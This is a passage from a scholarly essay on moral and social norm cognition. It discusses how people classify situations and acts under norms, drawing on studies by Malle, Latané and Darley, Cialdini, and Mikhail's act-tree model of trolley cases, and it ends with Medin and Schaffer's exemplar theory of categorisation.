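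This seems right, but if nobody consults the rules, then saying that a person has them mostly describes what he is good at noticing, and we still need to explain how he notices it. Even after a good moral education, he will have more than one thing to notice. The friend may be short of money himself, may have lied to the borrower last year and may be owed a favour, and all of these could matter.

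### Norms that come in bundles

Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, propose that people have two linked innate mechanisms. One acquires norms from the surrounding community, automatically and from an early age. The other puts them into effect by storing them in a database, detecting violations, and motivating people both to comply and to punish those who don't. The motivation to comply is partly independent of any reward, which is why people tip at roadside restaurants they will never visit again.

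To detect a violation, the second mechanism has to match a current event to a norm in the database, and Sripada and Stich don't explain how it does this. Much would depend on how the norms are expressed there. They point out that "murder" means, roughly, killing that isn't permitted, so "murder is wrong" is nearly true by definition. A mechanism that stored only that sentence would have to determine whether a killing was permitted before it could recognise it as murder.

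Sripada and Stich also leave open whether the database contains sentences. Perhaps people store exemplars, concrete instances such as stealing from a church collection plate, and judge a new act by its similarity to them. In the version that Sripada and Stich find more plausible, a person's recent thoughts and emotions activate some of her exemplars, and she compares the act only with those. She would then not have to search through every exemplar, but she may judge the same case differently at different times because of unrelated thoughts and emotions. Sripada and Stich call all this speculation.

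Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, gives more weight to how a person interprets the situation as a whole. Her account of how people come to follow a norm without deliberating goes roughly like this:

1. Cues in the surroundings lead the person to classify the situation as one of a familiar kind, such as a meal in a restaurant.
2. This activates a schema, which is a body of stored knowledge about situations of that kind. A schema for a sequence of events is called a script. In the restaurant script, people sit down, order, eat, pay and leave.
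3. The script brings with it expectations about what other people will do and what they think one ought to do.
4. Given those expectations, the person prefers to do as the norm requires.

Someone who has activated the restaurant script doesn't have to search through the norms for funerals, because the script brings the relevant norms to mind together. But the same events may fit more than one script. Suppose a man spends his Saturday moving an acquaintance's furniture. If this is a favour, an offer of cash may insult him, whereas if it is a job, failing to pay him is cheating. Bicchieri can explain which norm comes to mind once we know which script the acquaintance has activated, but the harder task is to explain why that script was activated.

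Bertram Malle's group has a similar view. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) list activation by context as one of the four main properties of the human norm system. In a later paper, Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that the norms for a given context form a network, with the most widely shared ones at its centre, and describe two ways a context might activate these norms.

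A person might notice enough features of her surroundings to conclude that she is probably in a library, and that conclusion would then activate the library norms as a set. Alternatively, each feature might activate its own norms, so that a chair, somebody else's phone and a person giving a speech would each bring a few to mind. She would not need to work out what kind of place she was in, and the resulting norms would suit a library only because certain things tend to be found together in libraries.

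The second possibility bears on whether classification comes first. She would still have to recognise a phone as a phone, but she would not need to think "this is a library". The two processes might also work together. A few activated norms could suggest a context, and the person could then look for features that confirm it. Malle and his co-authors say that nobody yet knows exactly how people do this.

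### Malle's norm-listing studies

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, tried to measure how tightly people connect norms with contexts. They showed 119 people photographs of everyday scenes. Each person saw four of eight scenes, which included a library, a beach, a cave and a boardroom. In up to a minute per scene, some people typed what they were supposed to do there, some what they were allowed to do, and some what they were not allowed to do. A sentence before each picture assigned a role, such as farm worker, because some norms apply only to people in particular positions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes.

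People listed about six norms per scene, averaging 6.37 when asked what they were supposed to do and 4.95 when asked about prohibitions. The researchers then took the ten most common answers for each scene. Of the 80 things that people were supposed to do, 87.5% came up for only one of the eight scenes, compared with 48.8% of prohibitions.

To check whether people were just typing whatever the picture reminded them of, the researchers ran a follow-up in which they asked other people simply what came to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched a common free association.

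In a second study, about 320 people saw a scene and then a series of 14 possible actions, and pressed a key to say whether each was something they were supposed to do there (or, in other groups, were allowed or forbidden to do). Half of the actions were "local", meaning that people in the first study had often listed them for that scene. The others came from the lists for other scenes. The average times for a "yes" were:

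| Question | Local actions | Actions from other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed to do this? | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Allowed to do this? | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Forbidden to do this? | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

Malle and colleagues suggest that a scene activates the relevant prescriptions as soon as people see it, so they only have to match the action on the screen with something already in mind. People seem to retrieve prohibitions only when they consider the action itself, which makes sense because it would be wasteful to think of everything one mustn't do on a beach when walking onto it. The researchers could not readily explain why people were slower with local prohibitions than with the others, and an unfinished replication with new scenes showed no such difference.

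The response times may instead reflect how easy the questions were. People accepted 95% of the local prescriptions but only about half of those from other scenes, so the second group probably contained many more doubtful cases, and people are slower when they are in doubt. "Borrow a book" may get a quick "yes" in a library just because the question is easy. The experiment also asked people about norms directly, so it is better evidence of what they can retrieve when asked than of what comes to mind when they walk into a library.

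If Malle and colleagues are right about prohibitions, the rule against vehicles in a park should come to mind when somebody considers driving in, and just seeing the park should not usually be enough. This would explain why the driver looking for a short cut overlooks the rule. She considers driving in, but she thinks of it as "getting there faster", which the prohibition doesn't mention.

A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests a further reason why prohibitions might be hard to find. It argues that when someone has fully internalised a norm, the forbidden option doesn't occur to her. If so, the strongest norms may be among the least likely to come to mind. A customer who never considers leaving without paying, for example, has no occasion to remember that she mustn't.

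### The smoke-filled room

The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied why bystanders fail to act in emergencies. In an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. After a few minutes, smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes, by which time it was thick enough to obscure vision.

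Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. In a second condition, the student sat with two confederates, who looked at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only one student in ten reported it. In a third condition, three real participants waited together, and somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups (38%). If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student waiting alone, the chance of at least one report in a group would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

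Latané and Darley explain whether a bystander helps in terms of a series of steps. He has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, and decide that he is responsible for acting. Their later book adds that he must also choose what to do and then do it. If he stops at any step, he won't help.

They have some evidence about the first two. Most of the students who were alone noticed the smoke within five seconds, but only about a quarter of those with company did, probably because people in a room with strangers keep their eyes on their work. That explains a delay of some seconds, but not six minutes of sitting in smoke. In interviews afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke all said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They had taken it for steam, or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire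 honestly.

On this account, the students accepted that one should report a fire but didn't classify the smoke as a sign of one, because the calm of the others made a harmless explanation more believable. This is probably the best evidence in the bystander research that a mistake in classification can stop people from acting on a norm they accept. But it depends on what the students said later, when "I thought it was steam" was much less embarrassing to say than "I thought it was a fire and was afraid of looking silly". The smoke also threatened the students themselves, so the case involves prudence at least as much as duty.

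In another experiment that Darley and Latané published the same year, it seems to be the later step that fails. Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were also listening. The students couldn't see how the others were reacting, and most seem to have realised that the emergency was real. So a person may classify a situation correctly, and even have the right norm in mind, without concluding that it requires anything of her.

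### Litter in a car park

Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, varied the cues but kept the decision the same. They put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital car park and watched whether returning drivers dropped them on the ground. Beforehand, the researchers had either covered the floor with litter or cleaned it. On the way to the car, each driver passed a confederate who either dropped a handbill or just walked by.

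In the dirty car park, 32% of drivers littered when the confederate just walked by, and 54% did when they saw him drop a handbill. In the clean one, littering was less common when they saw him drop a handbill (6%) than when he just walked by (14%).

Simple imitation can't explain this, since it should have increased littering in both places. Cialdini and his colleagues distinguish descriptive norms, about what most people do, from injunctive norms, about what people approve of. They think the falling handbill drew drivers' attention to the floor, and so to what most people evidently did there. The evidence from the clean car park is weak, because each group had only about 35 drivers, so the drop from 14% to 6% amounts to two or three people.

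A later experiment in the series comes closer to showing one norm activating another. The researchers varied the message on the handbill. About 10% of people dropped a handbill with a request not to litter, and about 25% dropped one promoting a visit to an art museum. The rates for messages about recycling, saving electricity and voting fell in between, rising in that order. One would expect this pattern if people store related norms close together, as in Malle's networks, so that a reminder of one partly activates its neighbours.

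Malle, Bello and Scheutz cite Cialdini's work for the claim that rubbish on the floor triggers the norm against littering. The car park results in that work mostly suggest the opposite, since people littered more where others already had. But in another experiment in the series, people who saw a single piece of litter in an otherwise clean place were, if anything, less likely to litter than those who saw none. The norm a cue activates seems to depend on the cue's surroundings.

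The cues may also have had no effect on which norm people thought of. Sripada and Stich point out that people who feel motivated to comply with a norm may still break it because another motive is stronger. A driver in the dirty car park may have remembered that he shouldn't litter, felt slightly guilty, and decided that one more piece of paper would make no difference. If so, the litter changed how much weight he gave the norm after it had come to mind. The littering rates would be the same either way. A low rate is also ambiguous, since a driver may take a handbill home because he wants to read it.

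Separating these possibilities requires a measure of what is in someone's mind before he acts. In *The Silence of the Library* (2003), Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis showed people a photograph of a library and told some of them that they would go there later. Those people were quicker to recognise words connected with silence, such as "quiet", than people who saw a railway station. In a second experiment, people who expected to visit the library also read words aloud more softly. People who saw the library but did not expect to visit it showed neither effect. This suggests that the norm became active before there was any occasion to obey or break it, and that seeing the library was not enough to activate it without a reason to go there.

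## What would the unconscious steps have to compute?

Libraries have a recognisable look, so it is fairly easy to imagine how a photograph of one could bring the norm of silence to mind. But many of the things that moral norms mention have no distinctive look. A man may make exactly the same movement whether he is shoving a stranger out of the path of a car or into it. To tell a rescue from an assault, an onlooker has to work out what the shove caused, in what order, and what the man was trying to achieve.

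John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, makes the most explicit proposal in *Universal moral grammar* (2007), where he models his theory on the linguist Noam Chomsky's. English speakers can tell immediately that a sentence they have never heard is ungrammatical, and Chomsky attributes this to an unconscious grammar that assigns a structure to each sentence. Mikhail suggests that people judge unfamiliar acts using an unconscious moral grammar. It gives each act a structural description, a mental representation of the act's parts, causes, effects and intended ends.

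Mikhail also follows the vision scientist David Marr, who thought researchers should ask what problem a mind has to solve before asking how the brain solves it. So the theory is mainly about what anyone would need to compute to get from a story to a verdict. Failure to find matching stages in the brain would not refute it.

### What the story leaves out

Mikhail's main examples are two "trolley problems", a kind of case that philosophers have argued about since the 1960s. In the first, a runaway train is about to kill five men on the track. A bystander can flip a switch that turns the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the only way to save the five is to throw a man off a footbridge into the train's path, so that his body stops it. In both cases, acting kills one man and saves five.

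In 1998, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke tested these cases on 40 people, who generally allowed the switch but not the push. Mikhail's lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), report a chi-square of 29.0, which measures how far the answers to the two cases differ. If half the people judged each case, that corresponds to roughly 19 out of 20 permitting the switch and 2 out of 20 permitting the push. Later web surveys found the same pattern, with little difference by sex, age, education or nationality, though people who fill in moral surveys on the web are not a representative sample of humanity.

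The stories mention a train, some men and a switch or a bridge. They don't label anything a battery (the legal term for touching someone without consent), a means or a side effect, and they needn't say what the agent was trying to do. Yet people's judgements differ as if they had been told all this. Mikhail calls this the poverty of the perceptual stimulus and concludes that the mind must supply what is missing. Readers similarly supply an unmarked grouping when they take "old men and women" to cover either all the women or only the old ones.

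A rival theory, from Joshua Greene and his colleagues, explains the same judgements partly by emotion. They propose that pushing a man off a bridge triggers a social and emotional response inherited from our primate ancestors, and that people can also reason abstractly about the numbers. This may well be true, but it doesn't remove the need for a structural description. Hugging a man on a bridge also involves laying hands on him, but it doesn't alarm people. To react differently to the push, the mind has to recognise it as a different kind of contact, and when someone is reading a story, it has to do so from words alone.

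### From the story to two act trees

Mikhail (2011) sets out the formal model in *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*. The model starts from the story's descriptions of action, such as "throwing the switch", and carries out five conversions, each of which adds one kind of structure.

The first step is to work out when each event happens. Ordinary verbs hide this timing, since "he killed the man" covers both a shove and a death that may come later. The model sets time zero at the moment the agent throws the switch or, in the footbridge case, throws the man. In the switch case, the train turns shortly after time zero, and the five are safe at that same moment. The train then hits the man on the side track, and he dies later. In the footbridge case, the agent touches the man just before time zero. The train then hits the man, and the five are safe only after that. The model leaves open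 whether the man dies before or after the five are safe.

The next conversion identifies what caused what. At the switch, the causal chain forks when the train turns, because turning it both spares the five and sends it towards the one. On the footbridge, a single chain runs from the touch through the throw and the collision to the rescue, and the man's death branches off from the collision. The reader has to fill in even some of these causal links, for example by assuming that a man's body can stop a train.

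Moral structure is simpler. The model labels a death as a bad effect and saving someone from death as a good one. These labels can't explain why people judge the two cases differently, since both contain the same good and bad effects.

The fourth conversion, to intentional structure, has to supply an aim that the story may not mention. Mikhail's rule is to presume that the agent aims at the good effect. Once the rescue is marked as the goal, whatever lies on the causal path from the agent's movement to the goal is a means, and whatever branches off is a side effect. Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, summarises the rule as labelling every bad effect a side effect. That would be too broad if it covered the collision in the footbridge case, because the train hitting the man is bad for him but is also how the agent means to stop the train.

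The last conversion produces deontic structure, which concerns what is forbidden, permitted or obligatory. The model labels parts of the act as legal wrongs, such as homicide and battery. Homicide is causing a death. Battery, in Mikhail's definition, quoted by Demont, is touching a person without his "express, implied or hypothetical consent". Someone who drags an unconscious swimmer out of the water does not commit battery, because he has the swimmer's hypothetical consent: the swimmer would have agreed if he could have been asked.

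Mikhail draws the results as act trees, with the path to the goal as a trunk. For the bystander at the switch, the tree looks like this:

- Trunk: throwing the switch; turning the train; keeping the train from killing the five (the end).
- Branch, growing from "turning the train": causing the train to hit the man (battery); causing his death (homicide).

For the footbridge:

- Trunk: touching the man (battery); throwing him (battery); causing the train to hit him (battery); keeping the train from killing the five (the end).
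- Branch, growing from "causing the train to hit him": causing his death (homicide).

The man's death is a side effect in both trees. The agent on the footbridge needs the man's body on the track, but the plan would have worked just as well if the man had got up afterwards and walked away.

The important difference is where the batteries are. On the footbridge, all three are on the trunk, so the agent intends each of them as a means. Mikhail holds that people unconsciously know a prohibition of intentional battery, which the act violates. At the switch, the only battery is on the branch. The bystander knows that the train will hit the man, but he doesn't intend it as an end or a means.

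Knowingly causing harm still needs a justification, and Mikhail appeals to the principle of double effect to provide one. Philosophers usually trace the principle to Thomas Aquinas. It is usually taken to permit an act with a bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the good is great enough to outweigh the bad, and no less harmful option is available. The bystander meets all these conditions, but the man on the footbridge fails at least the second because he intends the batteries.

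In Aristotle's terms, the conversions supply a minor premise, such as "this is an intentional battery", and the prohibition is the major premise. The model puts classification before the verdict, but classifying the act already requires some evaluation. The mind has to mark effects as good or bad before it can work out what the agent intended, and it has to work that out before it can tell whether he intended a battery. Joshua Knobe has evidence that a person's verdict on the act can also alter the tree.

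Demont doubts that the derivation produces an "ought". He argues that marking a death as bad only describes the situation further, and that the model then derives "forbidden" by using definitions borrowed from law. This objection isn't very damaging if the aim is to explain why people think the push is wrong, since the explanation needn't show that they are right. But Mikhail, following John Rawls, also hopes that principles discovered this way will turn out to be at least provisionally justified, and the objection is more serious for that aim.

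Another of Demont's objections is weaker. Demont argues that a computational theory can't guarantee a verdict where a rational person would always have one, because no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will finish. But it is often easy to tell that a particular program will finish, as with one that makes five passes over a story of half a dozen events.

### Probing the trees

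The two verdicts give only weak support to such detailed trees, because a much cruder theory, that people simply dislike pushing, would predict the same verdicts. Testing the trees requires evidence about their intermediate parts.

English sentences offer one way to test how people represent an act. "He saved the five by turning the train" fairly describes the bystander. "He saved the five by having the train hit a man" is false of the bystander but true of the agent on the footbridge. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) developed a series of linguistic probes to test whether a given tree matches how people represent an act. They first applied the probes to two classic moral dilemmas, and people's answers supported the trees drawn in advance.

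The answers also included some results that the trees had not predicted, and the next three of the paper's six studies looked for explanations. In the fifth, the researchers tried the method on a less familiar case to show how it could settle disputes about how people represent an action. They used the sixth to argue that the method captures those representations better than an alternative approach. The trees seem right in outline, but half the studies were needed to deal with what they got wrong or left out, and explanations found afterwards are weaker evidence than successful predictions.

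It is also hard to know when people build the tree. Someone who has just read about the footbridge can probably work out, when asked, that the collision was a means, whether or not she represented it that way when she judged the act. Malle's norm-listing studies had the same weakness.

The footbridge tree also implies that "he killed the man in order to save the five" should sound false, because it treats the man's death as only a side effect. Many English speakers would probably hear that sentence as a plain statement of what happened. A defender of the tree could say that they are using "killed" loosely, to cover the whole act of throwing a man under a train. That may be right, but then the wording of the probes matters a great deal.

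### Presuming good intentions

Much of the derivation depends on presuming that the agent aims at the good effect. Without that presumption, the bystander's tree could equally well show the one man's death as the agent's goal and the rescue of the five as a side effect, because the causal chain would be the same.

Any act raises this problem. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) describe a student who raises her hand to answer a question. By raising it, she also catches the eye of the student behind her, hits someone who has just stood up, creates a small breeze and increases the number of raised hands by one. Everyone assumes that she wanted to answer the question, though she caused the other effects just as much.

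Existing theories of how people read goals don't help much with a new act that has several striking effects. One view is that people learn what a given kind of agent typically brings about, but this can't apply to an act they have never seen. Another, well supported by studies of infants, is that people assume agents take the most efficient route to their goal. But throwing the switch is an equally efficient way to save the five and to kill the one. Levine and colleagues point out that several theories of moral judgement, including Greene's, simply assume that the agent means well.

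To test the presumption, the researchers gave people the story of Hank, who throws the switch. They left his aim out of one version. In another he wanted to save the five, and in the third he wanted to kill the man on the side track. Everyone then said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible and chose between two answers about why Hank had done it. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 169 participants.

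| What the story said about Hank's aim | Said he did it to save the five | Said it was permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 60 (98%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| To save the five | 53 of 54 (98%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| To kill the one | 18 of 55 (33%) | 27 of 55 (49%) |

Telling people that Hank meant well made almost no difference, as one would expect if they had already assumed it. The answers about his aim were about 15 times more likely if the first two groups did not really differ than if they could have differed by any amount. For permissibility, the ratio was only about four.

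People might have reached the same conclusion from the numbers, without presuming good intentions, since a man who liked killing could have left the switch alone and watched five people die. Levine and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment with one man on the main track and five on the side track. If Hank throws the switch in this case, anyone reasoning from the numbers should conclude that he wanted to kill. The researchers consider their studies, one of which tested preschool children, to be together the first direct support for a presumption of good intentions.

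The bottom row of the table is awkward for the rest of Mikhail's theory. If intending a battery makes the act wrong, almost nobody who accepted that Hank meant to kill should have called throwing the switch permissible. But of the 55 people in that row, 27 called it permissible and only 18 denied that he meant to kill. So at least nine accepted that he meant to kill a man and still thought he was allowed to throw the switch.

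Perhaps these people took the question to be more about throwing the switch than about Hank. A decent person might throw it in the same situation, and Hank's malice makes him a worse man without making the act impermissible. Some philosophers defend this distinction between judging an act and judging the person who does it. If ordinary people draw it too, intentions matter less to permissibility, and more to blame, than the principle of double effect suggests.

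Demont also attacks the presumption. He argues that if pursuing good and avoiding evil is an "innate instinct", as he quotes Mikhail saying, then a wrongdoer must have a defective instinct, and we should treat him rather than punish him. This confuses the person who acts with the person who judges him. A court, for example, can presume that a defendant is innocent without believing that criminals are ill. Levine and colleagues tested how onlookers interpret an act when nobody has told them its aim, and two-thirds of those who were told that Hank meant to kill gave up the charitable reading.

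### Effort and fireballs

Stories leave out most of what people see when they watch somebody act. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain moral judgements of animated scenes with a model that combines an intuitive theory of physics, roughly what people expect of moving objects, with an intuitive theory of other people's minds. The model has no concept of battery or consent, and no principle of double effect.

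Sosa and colleagues were responding to Rumen Iliev and his colleagues, who had found that simple visual features predict moral judgements. For example, people judge an agent more harshly the further he travels to do harm. Iliev's group proposed that people go straight from such features to a verdict. Sosa's group thinks distance matters because it shows effort, and effort shows how much the agent wanted the harm.

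An earlier manuscript by Sosa and colleagues gives the reasoning in a simple form. An observer assumes that an agent weighs the reward of a result against the cost of the action:

U(s; a) = R(s) − C(a)

Here U is the agent's utility, R the reward he gets from a state of the world s, and C the cost to him of an action a. An agent who chooses a costly action must have expected a reward at least as large. So if he goes to great trouble to harm someone, the harm must have been worth a lot to him. The model treats the severity of the moral judgement as proportional to that reward, and estimates the reward by adding up the effort over time:

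J(A) ∝ R_A(U_P) ∝ Σ c_A(a_t)

J(A) is how badly the observer judges agent A. R_A(U_P) is the reward A gets from what happens to the other person, called the patient, and c_A(a_t) is the effort A makes at moment t.

The videos showed an agent, a patient and a fireball that only the agent could see and that could burn only the patient. The model predicts that people will judge an agent more harshly for struggling to push the patient into the fireball than for giving him a small nudge, because struggling takes more effort. Sosa and colleagues report that the model fitted people's judgements in two experiments, one of which repeated a study by Iliev's group. The published version adds to the model the causal role of the agent's action in the outcome, and tests it in three experiments.

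This fills a gap in Mikhail's account. His second conversion requires information about what caused what, and the model of intuitive physics suggests how people could work that out by watching. The model also yields degrees of wrongness, which an act tree doesn't. But effort is an uncertain guide to desire. An agent who happens to be standing beside a button that burns the patient can press it with hardly any effort, however much he wants to. Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other deterrents, such as risk, delay and mental effort.

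The model has to identify the agent's goal before it can measure his effort. If he runs around in circles before attacking somebody, the running doesn't count, because it wasn't aimed at the harm. The fireball videos make the goal fairly obvious, since the agent either helps the patient or hurts him. In the trolley cases, pulling the lever both helps and hurts, so somebody would need to know that the effort wasn't aimed at a rescue before counting it as effort towards a killing.

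The absence of consent matters too. A boxer and a mugger both try as hard as they can to hurt someone. A model that uses only effort and harm would classify both acts as wrong, unless it could also represent that the boxer's opponent had agreed to the fight. Mikhail's definition of battery distinguishes the two cases because it includes the absence of consent. So the simpler model avoids a list of legal concepts partly because none of the scenes it is applied to requires one.

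### A rule, or a by-product?

Even if people's judgements fit the principle of double effect perfectly, they might only conform to it, as the planets conform to Kepler's laws.

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, turned this worry into a testable alternative. In what they call the basic model, a mechanism specific to morality works directly on the distinction between means and side effects, with a rule such as "harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect". They place Mikhail's theory close to this. In their own derived model, which has no such rule, people see harm as more intended when it is a means, for reasons unrelated to morality, and they judge intended harm more severely. The principle of double effect then describes the resulting judgments but is not part of the mechanism that produces them.

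They applied the same idea to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In one story, Ed is driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car. If he doesn't slow down, the cord will knock a climber off a cliff, and if he does, the five will die. Jack faces the same choice, except that the climber is already about to fall and could save himself by grabbing the cord if Jack slowed down. Neither man slows down. People tend to judge acts like Ed's more harshly than acts like Jack's, and in the derived model, this is because Ed seems to have caused the fall more than Jack did.

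People's disapproval might lead them to say that Ed caused the fall. To rule this out, Cushman and Young wrote versions of the stories with little at stake. The climber became a rock, and the driver was late for the theatre. Nobody should mind about the rock, so if people still say that Ed caused the fall more than Jack did, moral judgement can't be the reason. The study used six matched pairs of stories for each distinction, and both distinctions affected how people judged cause and intention in the harmless versions too. When the stories involved harm, the distinction between acting and failing to act affected moral judgements mainly through judgements of causation, and the distinction between means and side effects did so mainly through judgements of intention.

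This is good evidence against a separate moral rule about means and side effects. Mikhail's slides, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, arguably support the same conclusion. They list areas of law that use the analysis of ends, means and side effects, including hearsay and the taxation of charitable gifts as well as torture and the laws of war. Because lawyers use the analysis in such different areas, it looks like a general way of understanding what people are doing.

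But the derived model keeps most of the tree. An observer still has to work out what caused the harm and whether the agent intended it before she can judge him for intending it. She may do this with the same abilities she uses for non-moral cases, such as rocks and theatre trips. Mikhail could accept that and claim that only the last conversion, which classifies acts as battery or homicide, is specifically moral.

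The definitions in that last conversion come from law, which weakens the evidence they provide. Cushman and Greene (2011) argue that people construct general moral principles out of their intuitive responses to particular cases. This would explain why the principles are so complicated and peculiar. In the United States, for example, prosecutors can charge a robber with murder when a police officer shooting at the robber kills a bystander, even if the robber didn't intend anyone to die. If lawyers built their definitions over centuries to fit people's intuitions, the fit doesn't show that people use those definitions unconsciously. Similarly, a linguist who finds that English speakers follow the rules in a grammar book hasn't shown that they have the book in their heads, since its author wrote it by listening to them.

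Cushman (2014) notes that most psychological theories of double effect now treat it as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, and suggests that this may give philosophers a reason to doubt its moral importance. That reason would be modest. If people draw the distinction because they are good at telling what others intend, and if intentions matter morally, the distinction could still reflect something morally important, even as a by-product.

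### How much of it could be innate?

Mikhail thinks that at least part of the moral grammar is innate. His argument, again adapted from Chomsky, is that children make finer distinctions than anyone has taught them. Parents say "don't hit your sister", but very few explain the difference between a battery that is a means and one that is a foreseen side effect. Mikhail calls this the poverty of the moral stimulus. *Universal moral grammar* claims only that the evidence gives "at least modest support" to an innate moral faculty.

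The derived model weakens this argument considerably. If a child learns that hurting people on purpose is bad, and separately becomes good at telling what people do on purpose, she will make judgements that fit the principle of double effect without learning that principle or being born with it. Part of the ability to read intentions may still be innate, but that would not make a moral principle innate.

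The presumption of good intentions could come from experience in a similar way. Levine and colleagues describe infants who watch an adult pull a cloth with a toy on it. At ten months, they can't tell whether the adult wants the cloth or the toy unless they have already seen her reach for that toy. By twelve months, they assume she wants the toy. They may have learned what people usually want, and older children might likewise learn that people whose actions do both good and harm usually wanted the good. Levine and colleagues leave open whether the presumption is learned or built in.

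The concept of battery is harder to account for. Demont asks how anyone could show that a small child unconsciously understands it, when the definition includes consent that a person never gave but would have given. If children instead learn the concept from the people around them, Mikhail needs to explain how. They might start with something cruder, such as "hurting someone who doesn't want it", and refine it later. That seems more plausible than an innate legal definition, though it would give the innate grammar a much smaller role.

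Cultural variation is also a difficulty for a universal grammar. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to intentions differs with the kind of judgement, the kind of wrong and the society. Some societies have a norm of "opacity of mind", which discourages people from claiming to know what others think. Even within one society, people tend to excuse accidental harm more readily than accidental incest. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people take intentions into account when it seems worth the effort and the social risk, whereas in Mikhail's model working out the intention is a fixed step in reaching every verdict.

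A defender could reply that languages vary too, and that Chomsky's followers explain this by a common grammar with a few settings that children learn by listening. But the more settings the moral version needs, the less it predicts about any particular society. Mikhail's slides list "How much diversity?" as an open question.

In *The rise of moral cognition*, Greene doubts that there is a distinct moral faculty and compares morality to the concept of a vehicle. Mechanically, a motorcycle is more like a lawnmower than a sailboat, and a sailboat is more like a kite than a motorcycle, but we call both vehicles because of what they are for. He thinks moral judgements likewise share a function but no special mental machinery. If he is right, a juror recognises a battery with much the same abilities that the park attendant uses to recognise a scooter.

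## How does the mind decide that a case belongs to a category?

If Greene is right that a juror recognises a battery much as an attendant recognises a scooter, then we should be able to learn something about moral classification from studies of how people sort ordinary things. Mikhail's model relies on definitions, such as that of battery, but many psychologists doubt that people use definitions to sort everyday things. Some think people compare a new thing with a prototype, a mental summary of what members of the category are typically like. Others think people compare it with exemplars, the particular members they remember.

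### Robins, penguins and triangles

On the definitional view, every member of a category has certain features, and nothing outside the category has all of them. A triangle, for example, is a closed figure with three straight sides. If this view is right, no member should be a better example than any other. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, review evidence that most everyday categories don't fit this view, much of it from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues. A cow seems a better example of a mammal than a whale does, and people are quicker to confirm that something belongs to a category if it is a typical member. The features that make a member typical are often not required for membership. Flying helps make a robin a typical bird, but penguins are birds and can't fly. Rosch described such categories as having a "family resemblance" structure,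 a phrase from Wittgenstein, meaning that the members share many overlapping features but there may be no feature that they all share.

Typicality is weaker evidence against definitions than it seems. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* that people find some examples better than others even in sharply defined categories such as geometric figures. Somebody can know exactly what a triangle is and still think an equilateral one is the best example. A better reason for doubt is that nobody has managed to write down definitions of most ordinary words.

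People may also use a definition only when they need one. McHugh and his co-authors give the example of fruit, which botanists define as the part of a plant that contains the seeds. Shoppers don't think about seeds when they pick up an apple, but they may when somebody asks whether a tomato is a fruit. The council's definition of "vehicle" helped the park attendant in the same way.

The three accounts make different predictions about borderline cases. If the attendant uses a definition, the scooter either meets it or doesn't, so she can be in doubt only because she is unsure of the facts or because some word in the definition is unclear. If she uses prototypes, she should be in doubt when the scooter is about as far from a typical vehicle as from a typical non-vehicle. If she uses exemplars, her judgement depends on which particular things like the scooter she remembers. If she once saw a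 colleague fine somebody for riding one, that single memory could settle the matter for her the next time, though it would hardly change her idea of a typical vehicle.

### Nine cards

Prototype theory had some good experimental support. In a typical study, people learned to sort patterns into two groups, then saw the average pattern of each group for the first time. They classified these averages about as well as the patterns they had practised on. Several days later, they had forgotten more about the practised patterns than about the averages. They seemed to have stored a summary of each group and kept it while the details faded.

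Medin and Schaffer realised that people could produce the same results without storing a summary of each group. The average pattern resembles many members of its own group and few of the other, so someone who compared it only with remembered patterns would also classify it easily. To separate the two theories, they needed two patterns from the same group, where the one closer to the group's average also closely resembled more members of the other group.

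They made cards with geometric figures that varied in colour, form, size and number. Each feature had two possible values, such as red or green, so we can write a card as four digits. In their second experiment, people learned to sort nine cards:

- Group A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Group B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The prototype of group A is 1111, because in each position most of its members have a 1. The card 1110 differs from it in one feature, and 1010 differs in the same feature and one more. Prototype theory therefore predicts that people should find 1110 easier to learn than 1010, whichever features they pay most attention to. But 1110 is only one feature away from two cards in group B, 1100 and 0110. The two cards closest to 1010 are both in group A, and it differs from every card in group B in at least two features.

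Medin and Schaffer assumed that each mismatch between two cards multiplies their similarity by some number between 0 and 1. They took the chance of a card going into a group to be its total similarity to the remembered cards in that group, divided by its total similarity to all the remembered cards. If every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, 1110 has a 0.71 chance of going into group A and 1010 has a 0.85 chance. On this theory, 1010 should be the easier card to classify.

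The 32 participants went through the cards up to 16 times, and the experimenter told them after each answer whether they were right. They averaged 4.9 errors on 1110 and, as the exemplar theory predicted, fewer on 1010 (3.3).

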